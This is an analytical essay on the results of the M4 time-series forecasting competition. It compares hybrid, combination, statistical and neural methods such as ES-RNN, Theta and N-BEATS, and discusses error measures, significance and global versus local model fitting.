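5. The six pure machine learning entries did poorly. None of them beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

The 17 methods in the first finding are the ones that beat Comb, the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Agathangelou and colleagues report that ES-RNN's OWA was 8.6% lower than Comb's, FFORMA's was 6.7% lower, and the tenth-placed entry's was 3.2% lower. The third to sixth places were within one percentage point of each other. ES-RNN's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's, a large margin for these contests. Theta won M3 with an sMAPE only about 4% lower than Comb's.

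Makridakis concluded that "single statistical or ML methods are of limited value" and that forecasting should move toward hybrids and combinations. The top ten entries support this, with one hybrid, eight combinations and one single method. But that single method, a Theta variant by Legaki and Koutsouri, nearly won on yearly data.

### Scores by frequency

The table gives the OWA of five entries. Lower is better, and Naive2 scores 1. All the scores except Forecast Pro's come from *N-BEATS*, which compares the best entry of each type.

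| Entry | Type | Yearly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | Hybrid | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA | Combination with learned weights | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | Single statistical method | 0.788 | 0.905 | 0.861 |
| Forecast Pro | Commercial statistical software | 0.877 | 0.887 | 0.895 |
| Trotta | Pure machine learning | 0.859 | 0.941 | 0.915 |

On yearly data, Legaki and Koutsouri came within about 1% of ES-RNN and beat FFORMA, although their method fits each series separately and needs little computing. On monthly data, they were 8% behind ES-RNN, the winner. Forecast Pro had the best monthly result of the statistical entries in the table, but ES-RNN's error score was about 6% lower.

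The best pure machine learning entry, by B. Trotta, beat Forecast Pro by 2% on yearly data but lost to it by 6% on monthly data.

The contrast is clearer if we express each entry's improvement on Naive2 as a share of ES-RNN's. On yearly data, for example, ES-RNN improved on Naive2 by 22.2% and Legaki and Koutsouri by 21.2%, which is 95% of the winner's gain.

| Entry | Share of ES-RNN's gain, yearly | Share of ES-RNN's gain, monthly |
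|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 91% | 87% |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 95% | 58% |
| Forecast Pro | 55% | 69% |
| Trotta | 64% | 36% |

FFORMA's share hardly changes between the yearly and monthly data, even though its pool consists almost entirely of statistical methods. The monthly data were therefore hard for the two entries in the table that forecast each series with a single statistical method, not for statistical methods in general.

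Judging by the percentages Agathangelou and colleagues report, Comb had an overall OWA of about 0.898, just behind Forecast Pro and about 2% ahead of Trotta.

The six pure machine learning entries ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th out of 60. The contest had 49 entries, so the ranking must include benchmarks. Only Trotta's entry beat Naive2, by 14% on yearly data and 6% on monthly data. The organisers' fifth finding is accurate about the group but does not reflect Trotta's respectable yearly result. The other five entries were far behind Trotta's.

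The winners differed again at the remaining frequencies. On quarterly data, ES-RNN and FFORMA tied at 0.847, with Legaki and Koutsouri at 0.898. On the 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly series combined, FFORMA scored 0.914 and ES-RNN 0.920. Forecast Pro was the most accurate entry on the weekly series, as its makers report in Stellwagen and Darin (2020), *Forecasting the M4 competition weekly data*. Castle and colleagues found it very hard to beat a random walk on the daily series, which they attribute to the large amount of financial data. On the hourly series, entries did better if they handled the overlapping daily and weekly patterns well. Card, the Oxford team's entry, had an hourly sMAPE of 8.9%, while their simpler THIMA.log, which was about as accurate overall, had 18.4%.

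### Why the gaps differ

Yearly and monthly series differ in several ways at once, which makes the contrast hard to explain. The quarterly data don't help much, because they lie between the other two on nearly every count:

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, including hidden values | 37 | 100 | 234 |
| Seasonal periods in a year | None | 4 | 12 |
| Horizon in calendar time | 6 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
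| Legaki and Koutsouri's OWA above ES-RNN's | 1% | 6% | 8% |

The gap grows with the length of the series and the number of seasonal periods, and it shrinks as the horizon gets longer. Because these three factors change together across only three data points, their effects cannot be separated without other evidence.

A longer series should favour a method with more parameters, because it provides more data to estimate them. This is plausible for monthly data, but M4 doesn't test it directly. Trotta's entry did better relative to Naive2 on the short yearly series than on the long monthly ones, which doesn't fit a simple version of the argument.

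Longer histories also do little to improve the forecasts of simple methods. Castle and colleagues generated artificial yearly series of 250 observations and ran their methods on either the full series or the last 40 observations. Cardt, an improved version of Card, had an sMAPE of 22.5% with the full series, 14.0% with the last 40 observations, and 13.9% on series of only 28 observations. Castle and colleagues explain that occasional large shocks remove any advantage of using the whole series. Their simulation has no seasonality, however, and a long history might still help a method estimate a seasonal pattern.

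The evidence for seasonality as an explanation is better, though still indirect. Smyl blamed poor seasonal adjustment for his early networks' results on M3's monthly data, and the results of two of the Oxford team's methods also fit this explanation. THIMA.log's sMAPE was 2% lower than that of the updated Card on yearly data but 3% higher on monthly data. THIMA.log relies on the contest's standard seasonal adjustment, while Card estimates seasonality in its own way and has a calibration step that helps mainly with seasonal data.

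Legaki and Koutsouri's transformation helps with growth but does not specifically address seasonality, which may be why it helped mainly on the yearly data. But Card and THIMA.log also differ in other ways, and nobody has rerun the Theta variant with a better seasonal adjustment to see how much of the 8% gap would disappear.

Some of the monthly gap probably comes from averaging forecasts rather than from using neural networks. The median of four models beat the best of the four by about 4% on monthly data but only tied with it on yearly data. The original ES-RNN had a similar lead over the rewritten version, which did not use ensembling.

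These two comparisons come from different methods and agree quite well. If they carry over to Legaki and Koutsouri's entry, averaging could account for roughly half of its monthly deficit. One possible reason averaging helps more on monthly data is that each method makes its own errors in estimating the twelve seasonal factors, and these errors partly cancel. On yearly data, most of the error comes from shocks to the trend, which every method misses in the same way.

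None of the methods can foresee six years of shocks, so a long horizon might bring their accuracy closer together. The Oxford simulations support a form of this argument, since the better method gained little when noise dominated. Cardt's sMAPE was 14% lower than THIMA.log's with ordinary yearly shocks of 3%, but the difference was less than 1% with shocks of 9%. M4's yearly series lie between these cases, with typical shocks of about 6%.

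Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because ES-RNN improved on Naive2 by 22% on yearly data and only 16% on monthly data. A simple method achieved nearly as large an improvement on the yearly data.

The most likely source of that gain is Theta's halved trend, since the Oxford team's tests showed that halving the trend helps forecasts far more over six years than over one.

Results from two older contests, M3 and a 2011 contest on tourism data, allow a further check because both include Theta and Forecast Pro. The M4 row uses Legaki and Koutsouri's version of Theta. The measures differ between rows, so figures can only be compared within a row.

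| Data | Measure | Theta, yearly | Forecast Pro, yearly | Theta, monthly | Forecast Pro, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | sMAPE | 16.90 | 17.14 | 13.85 | 13.86 |
| Tourism | Percentage error | 23.45 | 26.36 | 22.11 | 19.91 |
| M4 | OWA | 0.788 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.887 |

Theta does better than Forecast Pro on yearly data in all three collections. Forecast Pro does better on monthly data in two of them, and in M3 the monthly scores are practically equal. Theta's advantage on yearly data therefore does not seem specific to M4.

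The tourism results also suggest that damping alone is not enough. On the yearly tourism series, exponential smoothing with a damped trend had an error of 28.15%, worse than the 23.61% for repeating the last value. The smoothing method estimates the amount of damping for each series, which is difficult with an average of 24 observations, whereas Theta always halves the fitted trend. The ordinary percentage error may exaggerate the difference, because it penalizes forecasts that are too high more than sMAPE does.

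**Subject matter.** The monthly collection contains more demographic series and fewer financial ones, which could in principle explain some of the contrast. *N-BEATS* breaks its own errors down by domain and gives the differences from ES-RNN, so it is possible to work out ES-RNN's error in each domain:

| Domain | ES-RNN's sMAPE, yearly | ES-RNN's sMAPE, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 9.7% | 4.5% |
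| Micro | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Other | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Macro | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Finance | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Industry | 16.4% | 13.1% |

If the yearly domains are given the same weights as in the monthly data, ES-RNN's yearly sMAPE stays at 13.2%, because the effects of the weight changes happen to cancel out. The mix of domains therefore does not explain the difference between its yearly and monthly errors. It could still affect the gaps between methods, but checking this would require the same breakdown for the other entries.

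### How firm the gaps are

Sixty methods form 1,770 pairs. If all were equally accurate, about 88 pairs would still differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level. Forecasters therefore use multiple-comparison tests, which set a stricter threshold. *The M3 Competition* (2005), a statistical re-analysis of the M3 contest, used such tests to compare every method with the best one and with the average, and found that their accuracy differed significantly.

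In M4, Legaki and Koutsouri trailed ES-RNN by 0.19 percentage points of sMAPE on yearly data and 0.88 points on monthly data. The standard errors that *N-BEATS* reports for its own differences from ES-RNN, combined across domains, are 0.033 points for yearly data and 0.016 for monthly data. If the standard errors for Legaki and Koutsouri's gaps are similar, the gaps are roughly 6 and 55 standard errors, and both are statistically significant.

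But this calculation treats the series as independent, which they are not, since they share booms and slumps. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the information in them. If, for example, the series held only as much information as a tenth as many independent ones, the standard errors would be about three times as large. The yearly gap would then be 1.8 standard errors, just below the conventional threshold for significance, while the monthly gap would still be about 17.

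Moving the forecast origin is a more direct test. In M3's yearly data, forecasting from one year earlier shifted the gap between THIMA.log and the Oxford team's logarithmic version of Theta by 2.5%, enough to reverse their order. Errors on M4's yearly data varied about as much between origins. ES-RNN led on yearly data by only 1%, so a contest held a year earlier might have had a different yearly winner.

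The monthly lead looks safer. When Castle and colleagues dropped the last month of M3's monthly series, the same two methods went from 1.3% apart to tied. A change of that size would leave most of ES-RNN's 6% lead over Forecast Pro. But one month is a much smaller shift than one year, and repeating the monthly comparison from forecast origins several years apart would be more convincing.

### Averages and typical series

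A mean can depend heavily on a minority of series. ES-RNN's average sMAPE on monthly data was 12.1%, but on half of the series its error was below 6.8%. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, recalculated OWA with the median error over all series in place of the mean, both for the top ten entries and for Naive2:

| Entry | Yearly | Monthly |
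|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.710 | 0.851 |
| FFORMA | 0.722 | 0.846 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | 0.705 | 0.915 |
| Median of four models | 0.726 | 0.867 |
| Comb | 0.772 | 0.903 |

By this measure, Legaki and Koutsouri lead the top ten on yearly data and FFORMA leads on monthly data, ahead of ES-RNN in both cases. The differences at the top are all below 1%, which suggests that these methods are about equally accurate on a typical series. ES-RNN's lead over FFORMA in the official monthly scores probably comes from series with large errors, where its forecasts were less far off.

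The main contrast still holds after the change. Legaki and Koutsouri's score is 9% better than Comb's on yearly data. On monthly data, it is 1% worse than Comb's and still 7% behind ES-RNN's.

Egrioglu and Fildes argue that the median is the right summary because the errors are very skewed, but skew alone does not make it the right choice. The median suits a user who wants to know what to expect from a single series. A company that forecasts thousands of products is better served by the mean, because it has to pay for its large errors and the median would stay the same however bad the worst half of its forecasts became.

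They also describe the changes in rank as dramatic, but in their own OWA figures the mean-based and median-based rankings of the top ten largely agree, with a correlation of 0.90 on yearly data and 0.94 on monthly data. For sMAPE alone, the monthly correlation is 0.745. They mark this as insignificant, although the threshold for significance in standard tables for ten items is about 0.65.

The share of series on which each method came first is harder to interpret. ES-RNN had the lowest sMAPE of the ten methods on 19% of the yearly series and 19% of the monthly series, nearly twice the 10% expected if all ten were equally good. The tenth-placed entry came second on this measure, with 14%. A method that often disagrees with the others will be the best on many series and the worst on many, while a combination of methods tends to rank in the middle. The share of first places therefore depends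 as much on how unusual a method is as on how good it is.

Direction accuracy is the share of steps on which a method correctly predicts a rise or a fall. On yearly data, ES-RNN was right 57% of the time and Legaki and Koutsouri only 47%, the lowest figure in the top ten. This odd result is partly due to the formula, which compares each forecast with the actual value one step earlier. The forecaster knows that value only for the first step. Suppose a series stands at 100 and then rises to 105 and 110, and a method forecasts 102 and 104. Both forecasts are above 100, but the second counts as a predicted fall because 104 is less than 105. Methods that damp the trend will often lose points this way when growth continues.

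### Other ways of pooling, and the erratum

ES-RNN's overall victory depends on counting each series equally, which gives most of the weight to yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition: a large real benchmark*, reranked the top 25 methods with equal weight on each of the six frequencies. The originally third-placed entry, a combination by Pawlikowski and colleagues, came first, followed by FFORMA and ES-RNN. The 414 hourly series influenced this order most, and leaving them out moved one method by 13 places.

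Weighting each frequency equally is a strange choice for anyone who mostly forecasts yearly or monthly series, since it gives an hourly series more than a hundred times the influence of a monthly one. But the exercise shows that M4's overall winner depends partly on how many series the organisers chose for each frequency. The scores within a frequency don't depend on those counts.

The library catalogue EconBiz lists an erratum to the organisers' 2018 paper, printed in the same journal in 2021, but gives no details. The erratum probably did not affect the scores. Two other articles share a single erratum a few pages later in the same issue, which suggests that the journal was printing collective notices. Mallona also recalculated ES-RNN's overall errors from the original forecasts and outcomes, and got the published figures of 11.374 for sMAPE and 1.536 for MASE.

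### What the organisers had predicted

The organisers filed ten predictions two and a half months before the contest ended. In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) judged that at least six were entirely correct, two were partly correct, one needed more information to settle, and one was wrong.

Filing predictions in advance is good practice, and it shows that the organisers didn't make them up afterwards. But their score of six out of ten is weak evidence of their understanding, because they marked their own predictions and it is unclear how many an informed outsider would have got right. Three earlier M competitions had already favoured simple methods and combinations, and the organisers had just finished a study in which machine learning did poorly on M3's monthly data.

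The organisers called ES-RNN's victory the biggest surprise of the contest. ES-RNN, which includes a neural network, had its largest lead over the statistical entries on monthly data, where the organisers' earlier study had found machine learning weak.

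## Whether the contest between machine learning and statistics was fair

The organisers concluded that machine learning on its own forecasts less accurately than statistical methods. Their evidence from M4 was six pure machine learning entries, which ranked between 23rd and 57th. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, still count this result as support for an earlier study by the organisers that reached the same conclusion.

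All entrants had the same rules, data and deadline, and they were free to train one large network on all 100,000 series. But six pure machine learning entries may not represent the whole class of methods. As with ARIMA in 1979, much depends on whether specialists do the forecasting, and few machine learning specialists submitted a pure entry to M4.

The six results also vary too much to support broad conclusions about pure machine learning methods, since Trotta's entry did far better than the other five. In 2022, Makridakis and colleagues conceded that no M4 entrant had used a deep learning model, meaning a network with many layers, so the contest could not assess deep learning. They presumably meant pure machine learning entries, since Smyl's monthly network had four LSTM layers.

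### The study of 1,045 monthly series

The organisers had more evidence from the earlier study. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical and ten machine learning methods on 1,045 of M3's monthly series. The machine learning methods included regression trees, nearest-neighbour forecasting and several kinds of neural network. The researchers withheld the last 18 months of each series and fitted every method to each series separately.

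In forecasts one month ahead, seven of the eight statistical methods had an sMAPE between 7.1% and 7.3%. The best machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, had 8.2%, and the LSTM had 11.7%. Naive2, the weakest statistical method at 8.6%, was more accurate than eight of the ten machine learning methods.

The choice of error measure matters more over the full 18 months, when machine learning lost clearly on sMAPE but only narrowly on MASE. The Bayesian network's sMAPE was 11% higher than Theta's (12.09% against 10.89%), but its MASE was 3% higher (0.93 against 0.90), and on MASE it beat both simple and Holt exponential smoothing.

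The design favoured the networks in that the researchers chose the transformation and seasonal adjustment that gave a standard feed-forward network the best forecasts of the withheld months, data a real forecaster wouldn't have. But the design also made the networks' task very hard. The standard network predicted each month from at most the previous five, using up to eleven hidden units. At full size it had 78 weights, which had to be estimated from only 81 to 126 observations per series.

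Under these conditions we would expect overfitting, and the study found signs of it. The feed-forward network fitted the training data more closely than ARIMA but forecast less accurately, and the LSTM had the closest fit and the least accurate forecasts of the three. Makridakis and colleagues argued that if the networks had learned anything, they should have beaten ARIMA, which is a linear counterpart of the feed-forward network. This doesn't follow, because a flexible model with little data can learn the noise. They are more careful in their conclusions, where they say that the length of the series may have been critical and ask for tests on much longer ones.

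### Do longer series change the ranking?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) ran such a test in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained five statistical and five machine learning methods on the first 18 observations, forecast the 19th, added it to the training data, and repeated this to the end of the series. At each step they ranked the ten methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

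The statistical methods ranked better when trained on up to 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the organisers' study. The machine learning methods overtook them as the training data grew. The statistical methods' early lead is hardly surprising, because the machine learning models predicted each value from the previous ten, which leaves only eight training examples in a series of 18 observations.

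This supports the objection to the 2018 study, but less fully than the paper's subtitle, "Size Matters", suggests. When the task was to forecast 18 steps ahead, as in M4's monthly data, the machine learning methods only matched the statistical ones. ARIMA had the best average rank over all training sizes, at 4.77, against 4.95 for the best machine learning method. The experiment also included no neural networks, so it doesn't show how much data an LSTM would need.

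Cerqueira and colleagues advise machine learning practitioners to start by collecting as much data as possible. Collecting much more is often impossible for data like M4's, since a thousand monthly observations cover 83 years and a typical yearly series in M4 has about 30 training observations. Trotta's entry improved on Naive2 by more on yearly data than on monthly data, which suggests that performance depends on more than the length of a single series, though one entry is weak evidence.

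### What the two labels mean

Other critics rejected the comparison itself. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2020) argue that "statistical" and "machine learning" name two research communities, not properties of methods. They point out that the organisers use "statistical" to mean roughly exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" to mean either neural networks and random forests or everything else.

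The categories of statistical and machine learning methods correspond poorly to linear and non-linear models, with which the organisers had respectively associated them. Exponential smoothing with a damped trend is a statistical method but is non-linear, and some standard machine learning methods are linear. Cerqueira and colleagues' test has the same problem, since one of their five machine learning methods is a form of linear regression on past values.

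Januschowski and colleagues propose nine other dimensions. Four concern the model itself: whether its fitting is local or global, whether it forecasts a distribution or a single number, how much computation it needs, and whether it is linear and its fitting problem convex, which makes the best parameters easier to find. The other five are matters of degree or research culture:

- whether the patterns come from the data or from the modeller's assumptions
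- whether the forecast comes from one model or several
- whether the model describes the whole series or only the future given the past
- whether theory guarantees anything about the results
- whether the aim is to explain or to predict

Some of these distinctions are also unclear. For example, an automatic ARIMA program fits many models and keeps one, and Januschowski and colleagues admit they don't know whether to call this a single model or a combination.

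Here are four leading M4 entries on the dimensions that separate them most clearly:

| Entry | Organisers' label | Fitting | Source of the patterns | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | Hybrid | Local smoothing, global network | Level and seasonality assumed, trend learned | Average of many networks |
| FFORMA | Combination | Local methods, global weights | Mostly assumed, weights learned | Weighted average of nine methods |
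| Median of four models | Combination | Local | Assumed | Median of four methods |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | Statistical | Local | Assumed | Single method |

The organisers' labels put the winner, ES-RNN, in a different category from the runner-up, FFORMA, which they group with the median of four models. Sorting the entries by type of fitting puts the top two together, because only they have parameters fitted to the whole collection of series. Smyl calls ES-RNN "hybrid and hierarchical", where "hierarchical" means that it combines these shared parameters with others specific to each series. But four entries can't show that global fitting caused the success, since ES-RNN and FFORMA also average many forecasts. The leading entries also aren't independent tests of their categories. *Correlation analysis of forecasting methods* (2020) found that the errors of the top ten were correlated, largely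 because many of them combine the same well-known techniques.

Januschowski and colleagues suggest testing the parts of ES-RNN separately, and their own results with DeepAR are a rough substitute for such a test. DeepAR is a global recurrent network with no exponential smoothing component. With its default settings, it had an OWA of 0.837 on M4, against 0.821 for ES-RNN and 0.838 for FFORMA, so it would have come second. The researchers worked at Amazon, which developed DeepAR, and they ran it after the outcomes were public. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with the view that a pure neural network can't forecast such data well.

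Comparisons of computing time also change when training and forecasting are counted separately. On a large set of weekly retail data, automatic exponential smoothing took about 30 milliseconds per series, while DeepAR took an hour to train and then about 100 milliseconds per series. A company that forecasts every day but retrains once a month can spread that hour over a month of forecasts, whereas M4's entrants had to forecast each series only once.

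Barker, in another commentary on M4, divides methods into structured and unstructured models. A structured model prescribes the form of the pattern, such as a level plus a trend and a seasonal cycle, while an unstructured model has to find the pattern in the data. This distinction is close to Januschowski and colleagues' contrast between assumed and learned patterns. It also gives a reason for the poor results of 2018, because a model that assumes little needs a lot of data.

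The organisers accepted much of this. In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and colleagues write that machine learning methods need adequate data, especially when series have trends and seasonality, because they assume so little. In their defence, they say that deep learning for time series was in its infancy and had no mature public software when they carried out their first study in early 2017. This fairly answers the charge that they ignored better methods, but it also means that their result describes the networks of 2017 trained on one short series at a time.

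### One function for many series

How much data a model has depends on whether it is fitted locally, to one series, or globally, to many. M4's average monthly series has a little over 200 training observations, but the monthly collection has more than ten million. The traditional worry about global fitting is that a single model must suit unrelated series.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that this worry is unfounded in principle. Suppose a local method forecasts 130 for the series 100, 110, 120 and forecasts 118 for the series 130, 90, 120. A single function can give both forecasts because it takes a series' history as input, and the two histories differ. The same holds for any finite number of series. If two histories are identical, the local method gives them the same forecast, so a single function can do the same.

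The function needs enough of the history as input. If its only input were the last value, which is 120 in both series, it would have to give both the same forecast. Global models therefore need to use more past values than local ones.

The proof removes the objection that global methods can only work on similar series. It doesn't show whether a program could find a useful function of this kind, because a giant table that lists every history next to its local forecast would satisfy the proof.

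A second argument explains why pooling might improve forecasts. Let there be $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each. A local method picks one of $H$ candidate functions for each series, and a global method picks one of $J$ candidates for all of them. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected error on new data exceeds the training error by less than

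$$\text{local: } \sqrt{\frac{K\log H+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \qquad\qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{\log J+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

In the local formula, the number of series, $K$, multiplies both the main term in the numerator and the denominator, so adding series hardly lowers the limit. In the global formula, $K$ appears only in the denominator. For 23,000 yearly series with 25 effective observations each and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 0.30 for a local method with 100 candidates per series and about 0.005 for a global method that searches a trillion candidates.

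Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that global models can be much more complex than local ones. Holt's method has two smoothing parameters per series, or 46,000 across 23,000 series, so it is misleading to call it simple when it runs on the whole collection. But they compare worst-case limits on error, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. Their conclusion also requires the global model to fit the training data about as well as the local ones do, and the series to be independent, which M4's are not.

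One of the theory's predictions held on data from M1, M3, M4 and the tourism contest: exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta tended to fit the training data better than global models did, but their errors rose more on new data.

### Global models on yearly and monthly data

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately simple global models, without seasonal adjustment or forecast averaging. One model, for M4's yearly data, predicts the next value from the last 12 values and their squares, using the same 24 coefficients for all 23,000 series. Its MASE of 3.01 would have been the second best in the contest on yearly data.

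This is a striking result for so small a model, but MASE is only half of OWA, and the researchers had tried several types of model on outcomes that were already public. Global fitting also isn't necessary for this level of accuracy, since THIMA.log, the Oxford team's local method that halves the past trend, has a yearly MASE of 3.05.

On monthly data, a global linear model came close to the standard local methods with far fewer parameters, and non-linear models did better. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also divided the 48,000 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group. These ten models beat both the local methods and the single linear model. The series within a random group are no more alike than those in the full collection, so the gain must have come from the extra parameters. The researchers compared their models with automatic ARIMA, exponential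 smoothing and Theta individually, but not with combinations of methods, which a global model would have had to beat in M4.

Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, also used M4's monthly data to compare global neural networks with traditional models fitted series by series. They found global fitting promising, at least with suitable strategies for extracting information from a large and diverse collection of series. Makridakis and his two co-authors from the 2018 study were among the researchers, so the organisers had come to see global fitting as one of M4's main lessons.

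When Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled all of M4, from hourly to yearly data, a global linear model that used the last 12 values had a one-step MASE of 0.928, worse than the 0.762 of automatic ARIMA. A global neural network scored 0.815. Its score fell to 0.760, slightly better than ARIMA's, only after the researchers added the frequency and other features of each series to its inputs.

Makridakis and colleagues found a worse failure in 2022. Their global linear model had an sMAPE of 17.6% on M3's monthly series, compared with 16.9% for Naive2 and 13.8% for the median of exponential smoothing and ARIMA. On the yearly series, it was only about 1% behind that median. One likely reason is that the monthly model used only 18 past values, while Montero-Manso and Hyndman needed about 25 to beat the local methods on M1's monthly data. A model without seasonal adjustment has to learn the seasonal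 pattern from values a year or more back, and yearly data have no such pattern.

The same 2022 study comes closest to a direct test of the organisers' original conclusion, because Makridakis and colleagues returned to the 1,045 monthly series of 2018 with global networks from Amazon's GluonTS software. All columns except the last give sMAPE:

| Method | Fitting | 1 month ahead | 18 months ahead | Average | MASE |
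|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Local | 8.24% | 15.63% | 11.17% | 0.90 |
| Median of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | Local | 7.91% | 15.07% | 10.97% | 0.88 |
| Feed-forward network from 2018 | Local | 7.98% | 17.20% | 12.29% | 0.96 |
| Feed-forward networks | Global | 10.35% | 14.08% | 11.51% | 0.91 |
| DeepAR | Global | 8.05% | 15.16% | 11.25% | 0.93 |
| Median of 200 networks of four types | Global | 8.55% | 13.81% | 10.41% | 0.86 |

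The 200 networks together beat the statistical median by 5% on sMAPE and 2% on MASE, reversing the 2018 result on the same data. They took about two weeks of computing time, compared with 78 minutes for the two statistical models. No single type of network beat exponential smoothing on either average, so the reversal depended on combining networks as well as on global fitting. The two rows for feed-forward networks suggest that switching from local to global fitting cut the average sMAPE by about 6%, but the global networks also had a different design and were tuned more carefully.

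A larger comparison, *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 24 methods on about 76,000 monthly and quarterly series, 95% of them from M4. NHITS, a global neural network, had the lowest sMAPE, and exponential smoothing came a close second. The other 15 global methods, 11 of them neural networks, all did worse than exponential smoothing, which fits each series separately. Global fitting can evidently improve a method's forecasts, but many designs don't benefit from it.

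Both studies also found that the ranking depends on how far ahead the methods forecast. In *ModelRadar*, exponential smoothing and Theta were best one step ahead, and NHITS was best at the last step, 12 months or four quarters ahead. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to training. Statistical software usually chooses parameters that minimise the error one step ahead, while their global networks learned to forecast the whole horizon. To check this, they refitted Holt's method to minimise its average error over 18 months. It became less accurate at short horizons and more accurate at long ones, so local methods may be able to gain some of the global networks' advantage.

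Training for the whole horizon doesn't always help, however. In the 2018 study, a local feed-forward network that produced all 18 forecasts at once had an sMAPE of 16.2% for months 13 to 18. One that forecast a single month at a time, using each forecast as input for the next, had an sMAPE of 15.0%. The network with 18 outputs had more weights to estimate and fewer training examples in each short series. Pooling thousands of series would provide more examples.

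## Pure neural networks on M4 after the competition

In 2019, Boris Oreshkin and three colleagues set out to challenge the organisers' conclusion that forecasting should move toward hybrids and combinations. Their network, N-BEATS, does not use exponential smoothing, remove seasonal patterns or rescale its inputs. *N-BEATS* reports a lower OWA for the network than for ES-RNN on yearly, quarterly and monthly data.

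### How N-BEATS builds a forecast

N-BEATS is a global method, with one set of weights for all the yearly series and another for all the monthly ones. Its input is a window of recent values two to seven times as long as the horizon, or 12 to 42 years for yearly data and 36 to 126 months for monthly data.

The network is a chain of blocks. Each block passes its input $x_\ell$ through four fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. The block then produces a partial forecast $\hat{y}_\ell$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}_\ell$ of its own input. The next block receives only what the reconstruction missed, and the final forecast is the sum of the partial ones:

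$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_\ell \hat{y}_\ell$$

Suppose a window contains 100, 104, 110 and 114, and the network has to forecast two more values:

| | Input | Reconstruction | Partial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100, 104, 110, 114 | 100, 105, 110, 115 | 120, 125 |
| Block 2 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Sum | | | 120, 124 |

Here block 1 has captured the steady growth and block 2 the small alternation around it. Real blocks rarely separate the patterns this cleanly. Training adjusts all the blocks together to reduce the error of the summed forecast and sets no separate target for the reconstructions, so each block learns to remove whatever would make it harder for later blocks to improve the forecast.

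At each training step, the program picks 1,024 series at random and a random forecast date in each. For yearly and monthly data, the date always falls within the last one and a half horizons of the training data (nine years and 27 months, respectively), so the network learns mostly from recent history.

### Generic blocks and trend-and-seasonality blocks

A block's layers produce a few coefficients, and the block's forecast is a sum of basic curves weighted by those coefficients. In the generic version, which has 30 blocks and about 150 layers, the network also learns the curves. The curves it learned have no recognisable shape.

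The other version uses fixed curves. Its first three blocks model the trend with a polynomial of low degree, such as

$$\hat{y}_t = \theta_0 + \theta_1 t + \theta_2 t^2$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 5/6 over a six-year horizon. With coefficients of 110, 30 and −12, the forecasts are 110.0, 114.7, 118.7, 122.0, 124.7 and 126.7. Growth slows every year, as it does with a damped trend, but here the network works out the amount of damping from the series' history and from what it has learned on other series.

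Three more blocks model seasonality as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Oreshkin and colleagues plot examples in which the two parts look like a smooth trend and a repeating pattern. But the waves don't force the seasonal part to repeat every year. For monthly data, each wave completes a whole number of cycles, up to eight, in the 18-month horizon, so none has a period of exactly twelve months. Together they give 17 independent curves for 18 forecasts, which is enough to fit almost any path, including a trend.

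The validation results fit this reading. The sMAPE was 11.19% with only two seasonality blocks, 11.57% with only two trend blocks, and 11.04% with one block of each kind. The separation into trend and seasonality probably depends a good deal on the trend blocks coming first.

### Results against the 2018 winner

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.821 |
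| N-BEATS, generic | 0.765 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.797 |
| N-BEATS, trend and seasonality | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, both versions pooled | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.795 |

The pooled version of N-BEATS has an overall OWA 3% lower than ES-RNN's. The gain is largest on quarterly data, at nearly 6%, compared with 2.6% on yearly data and 2.0% on monthly data. Its overall OWA is also 13% lower than the 0.915 scored by Trotta's entry, the best pure machine learning method of 2018.

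N-BEATS's monthly gain over ES-RNN varies by type of series. Its sMAPE was lower on demographic, finance and industry series, but slightly higher on macro series and 0.34 percentage points higher on micro series. Over all monthly series, its sMAPE was less than 1% lower (12.02% against 12.13%), so most of the improvement in monthly OWA must come from MASE.

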